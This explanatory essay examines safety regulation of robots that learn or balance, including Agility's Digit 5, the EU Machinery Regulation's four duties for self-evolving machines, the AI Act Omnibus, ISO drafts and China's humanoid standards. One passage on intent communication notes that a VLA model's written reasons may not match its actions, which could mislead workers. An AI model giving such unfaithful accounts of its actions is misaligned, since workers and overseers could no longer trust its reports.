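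A robot that needs power to balance falls after a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop is safe only if the robot comes to rest in a position it can hold without power. After a category 2 stop, the robot stays up for as long as its balance software works, so that software arguably becomes part of a safety function and needs its own performance level.

Sitting or squatting first is a partial solution. It lowers the centre of mass, so a fall releases less energy, and a robot that is properly seated can lose power without toppling. But sitting down takes time and space, and the robot needs working motors and software to do it.

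### Digit 5

On 15 September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that uses this approach. Earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers, but Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without them, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The robot uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people, and gives visual and audible signals before it moves. The company says software-based safety controls govern the robot's response in real time.

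According to the press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot will respond to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. In the company's video, the robot ducks low.

The design addresses the right problem, since it gives the robot a safer option than freezing or switching off. But it still depends on detecting the person, and the announcement gives no figures for missed detections, stopping distances or falls. Claims Journal notes that legged robots remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled ones.

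Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility has also teamed up with FORT Robotics, whose pendant lets a person stop a robot instantly. The pendant is useful if the robot's own sensors miss someone, as long as pressing the button makes Digit settle into a stable position and doesn't just cut the power.

These are the company's claims about its design. Certification requires an outside body to examine the safety functions and the evidence for them. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit's person-detection system, described in a 2026 release how it and Agility would check Digit's safety software and AI components against standards such as ISO 13849 "before final third-party certification". Neither Claims Journal nor Pearl reports that Digit 5 has obtained that certification. An earlier Digit model passed an inspection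 that Agility called "OSHA-recognized", referring to the American workplace safety agency. The standard for balancing robots is still a draft.

Before the launch, Agility said it was on track to deliver a "cooperatively safe" humanoid in 2026. It unveiled one, Digit 5, that year, but Koetsier reports that the robot will ship in 2027.

Agility also points to more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours are good evidence that its robots can do useful work, but they come from the earlier models, which worked behind barriers. Even if Digit 5 had worked all of them among people without a dangerous failure, the rule of three from the previous section would show only that such failures happen less than about 46 times in a million hours, whereas PL d allows one in that time.

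## What do new laws and standards require of robots that learn?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, the year Digit 5 is due to ship. It protects consumers as well as workers and adds requirements for machines that learn.

These duties fall on the manufacturer, a term that includes anyone who builds a machine for their own use. At the workbench the manufacturer is the integrator, because an arm is only "partly completed machinery" until it has a task. Following a standard remains voluntary, but a machine built to one that the European Commission has listed as "harmonised" is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

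### Four duties for "self-evolving" machines

Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements. Four of them apply to machines that are built to act with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving".

The first duty is to communicate planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "where relevant". The annex gives "what it is going to do and why" as examples. The duty appears under ergonomics, among rules on fatigue and stress, and sets no threshold for how many workers must understand the robot or how early. An engineer could use the video test from legibility research to measure whether workers understand what the robot is going to do. Testing whether they understand why is harder, because a VLA model's written reasons may not match its actions. A manufacturer that displayed those reasons could appear to comply and still mislead the worker.

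The machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". The movement limit is the easiest of the four duties to test, because a safety function can stop the arm at a boundary and an engineer can check that it does. The task limit needs a list of permitted tasks, such as the four fixed skills suggested earlier for the workbench.

The recording duty covers only software that performs a safety function. The machine must record that software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year in case a national authority asks for them. A learned person detector would be covered, but a VLA model that no safety function depends on would not. After an accident, investigators might therefore know where the detector had placed the worker but have no record of why the arm held the screwdriver blade first. The annex doesn't specify how detailed the record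 must be. Storing thirty distance readings a second would be easy, at 216 million readings over 2,000 working hours, but they wouldn't show why the network missed someone.

Finally, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine "in order to maintain its inherent safety". The annex doesn't specify who makes the correction, by what means or how quickly. The correction might be a worker pushing the arm or telling it to wait. It might also be an engineer overriding or undoing what the machine has learned, which fits the reference to inherent safety better. The duty presumably goes beyond a stop button, because Annex III already requires one on nearly every machine. There is no test for whether an arm that travels 19 cm before it registers the word "wait" complies.

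Another clause covers every machine, including robots that learn from pushes. It bars both the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. The workbench arm may learn to carry the screwdriver lower, but it must not learn to exceed a speed limit.

The requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer whose VLA model can't produce truthful explanations of its actions could try to rely on this provision.

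### Does a frozen policy count?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the four duties apply to a policy whose parameters stay fixed after training. Most learned policies are of this kind. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, says that only a small subset of AI applications keep updating their parameters while in use. It also suggests that the regulation may depend on what a system can do rather than on when it learns, in which case the duties could apply to fixed policies too.

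The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, support both readings. They state that outside assessment of safety software should not extend to software "incapable of learning or evolving". A frozen policy can't learn once it is installed, so it seems to be exempt. But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programmed a VLA model's motions in that sense. The recitals also justify stricter treatment of self-evolving systems by their opacity and dependence on data, which frozen networks share.

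A policy that never changes probably falls outside the ordinary meaning of "evolving". A policy that its developer retrains every few months on workers' corrections is harder to classify, because its behaviour evolves by design even if it doesn't do so on the factory floor. However the policy is classified, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

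Official guidance could settle the matter in practice, but the Commission hasn't issued any on this point. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026, including those on cybersecurity and vibration, but the editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI in safety functions. The official guide won't be binding, so a court could read the regulation differently.

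If the narrow reading prevails, the duties to show intent and accept correction will not apply to most of the robots that prompted them. An integrator planning a VLA-controlled bench for 2027 would be wise to assume that the duties apply.

### When an outside body has to check

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part when a system with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirms that the notified body examines only that system, not the rest of the machine. If an integrator buys a learned safety component that a notified body has already assessed, the machine doesn't need another assessment just because it contains that component.

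A person detector that goes on learning at the workbench would therefore need to be assessed by a notified body. A frozen detector may well need this too, because devices that detect people are on a second list. Manufacturers of devices on that list may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that officials were reviewing about 670 existing standards and would add restrictions to those that miss new requirements, such as the ones on AI. Until a standard fully covers learned detectors, manufacturers will need an outside assessment even if they freeze the network.

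Industrial robots as such are on neither list. Under either reading, the integrator alone may assess the VLA model that moves the arm, even though the model is the least predictable part of the application. That changes if a safety function depends on the model, for example if the risk assessment relies on it to keep the blade turned away.

The regulation's rules on updates are also fairly lenient. A change requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". This means that the manufacturer didn't plan for it, that it creates or increases a risk, and that it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. If an unplanned update makes the arm hand over the screwdriver blade first, and the factory responds by putting a sheath on the blade, the update probably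 isn't a substantial modification. Under ISO 10218, though, the integrator would still have to validate the changed application.

### What happened to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in 2024 and was going to apply to high-risk AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves most requirements to the law for each sector.

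The Commission must now add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's article on human oversight includes the ability to override or interrupt a system, so the new text could make the vague duty of correction more specific.

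The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives late standards and guidance as the main reasons. The Machinery Regulation's starting date didn't change, so for about 18 months the four duties will be the EU's main specific rules for machines that learn.

Even the 2028 requirements may not apply to the workbench VLA model. They will cover AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component or is itself the machine, and an AI component is high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, AI intended solely for automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function.

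### The standards in late 2026

A manufacturer usually shows compliance with a broad legal duty by following a detailed standard. For robots that learn or balance, several of these standards are unfinished.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | In preparation, with no publication date |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | In final approval in September 2026 |
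| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Published in 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | Still in draft in 2025 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | US adoption of ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 |

The first two entries come from Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a buyer's guide. The guide reviewed five ISO documents on the safety of humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published.

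ISO 25785-1 matters most for a two-legged robot like Digit. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It also generally requires a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped, but allows a monitored stop with the power on where operation demands it. A two-legged robot may fall if it loses power, so its manufacturer needs to show that it can come to rest safely first. Without the standard, each manufacturer has to work out its own way to show this.

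The new ISO 13482 will replace the 2014 edition on personal-care robots. The right standard for a humanoid depends on its job. The same machine could need one standard for moving boxes in a factory and another for helping someone at home, so a buyer has to decide how the robot will be used before asking whether it complies.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It sorts AI by how it is used and by how well existing safety methods fit it. A learned detector that can stop the arm by itself is in the most demanding category of use. A VLA model is in the least demanding category if it is fully separate from the safety functions and can't affect them even indirectly. The report recognises three classes of technology: AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. This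 classification helps an engineer decide what evidence to look for, but it doesn't provide a performance level. The planned successor is meant to turn the guidance into requirements.

In the United States, R15.06-2025 adopts the content of ISO 10218, so it doesn't address learned policies either. The standard is voluntary, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no regulation specifically for robots. OSHA can still act against an employer under the general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards, and a published standard helps show which hazards an industry recognises. American factories therefore have good reason to follow R15.06, but no federal rule imposes duties equivalent to the EU's on communication and correction.

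### China's first humanoid standards

China has begun with detailed numbers for humanoid robots. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). One sets out general terms and a framework. Four cover perception, planning, movement and handling objects, and the sixth specifies a simulated platform for testing different companies' robots in the same scenes under the same rules.

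Many of the figures concern whether a robot can do useful work:

| Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Updating its measurements of its own body | At least 200 times a second |
| Calculating a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
| Grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping a soft or fragile object | At least 85% success |
| Walking on level ground, unloaded | Able to reach at least 1 m/s |

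E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the movement standard, calls these figures a minimum. They are low for a workbench, where a robot that fumbled one screwdriver in ten would fail 24 times a shift.

The best-known safety figure is a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 m/s when a humanoid approaches people, about half the pace of a stroll. Beijing Daily also calls it a "red line", but it is only a recommendation. A single speed is easy to understand and test, but it doesn't account for the robot's mass. By the two-mass model used earlier, a 60 kg humanoid walking into someone's chest at 0.5 m/s would exert a force of about 330 N, even if only half its mass counted. ISO's limit for a brief impact is 280 N. The robot would have to slow to 0.43 m/s to meet that limit, or to 0.17 m/s to meet the newer pain data. A speed limit also does little to protect someone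 standing where the robot falls.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from China's industry ministry. It aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies putting them into practice. The standards would cover, among other subjects, capability grades, unique identifiers for robots, safety and ethics. Public comment on the draft closed on 23 September 2026.

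### Intent, correction and proof

The three approaches differ most in what they ask a robot to do for the person beside it.

| | EU Machinery Regulation | ISO 10218 and its US adoption | China's first six standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the robot show its intent? | Yes, where relevant, if it is self-evolving | Status lamps and warnings, but not its next movement | Beijing Daily mentions no such duty |
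| Must it accept correction? | Yes, at all times, if it is self-evolving | It must stop on command; hand guiding is optional | Beijing Daily mentions no such duty |
| Who proves it? | The manufacturer, plus a notified body for self-evolving safety systems | The integrator, who validates the application | Companies can compare results on a shared simulated test |

The EU requires the most but offers the fewest ways to measure compliance. Its regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce the psychological stress of working with a machine, but gives no way to measure it. The Chinese standards set a common test and clear thresholds, but mostly for things other than what a worker needs to know. A humanoid could meet every threshold in the table above and give no sign of which hand it was reaching for. ISO 10218 has the best-developed tests for contact, but it leaves signalling intent largely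 to the integrator.

### Binding rules now, or later?

One argument for waiting is that a duty can turn into paperwork if there is no test for whether it has been met. One notified body might accept a lamp as communication of planned actions while another demands a projected path. That uncertainty would be hardest on small firms, and the EU estimates that about 98 per cent of machinery companies are small or medium-sized. The EU accepted a similar argument when it delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules because standards were lacking. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, who runs Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation. Agility sells humanoids, so it has a commercial interest in how they are regulated.

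A test adopted too early could be worse than no test. If regulators had adopted the legibility score when researchers first proposed it, manufacturers might now be building arms that swing wide to score well but confuse the people watching. The 0.5 m/s limit could cause a similar but milder problem if buyers take it as proof that contact would be harmless.

But companies are deploying robots without waiting for the standards. Xinhua reports that Chinese authorities launched an initiative in June 2026 that aims to build the capacity to deploy humanoid robots at the scale of 10,000 units. Decision records and a reliable override are much cheaper to design in than to add to robots already at work. The EU's duties also set objectives without prescribing a method, so they are less likely than a numerical threshold to lock in a bad technique.

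Research alone may not produce the tests either. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to standards and social questions. Researchers have been measuring how well people read a robot's motion since at least 2013, but no standard has used their methods to set a pass mark. A legal duty gives manufacturers a reason to pay for that work.

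The case for binding rules now is stronger, as long as regulators base enforcement on what engineers can measure. Authorities can already check movement boundaries, stopping and records. For intent and correction, the Commission could publish a provisional test that measures, for example, how often workers name the robot's goal before it arrives and how far the arm travels after someone says "wait". It could then revise the test as results come in. It should also state whether the duties apply to robots with frozen policies, since that decides how many robots they cover.
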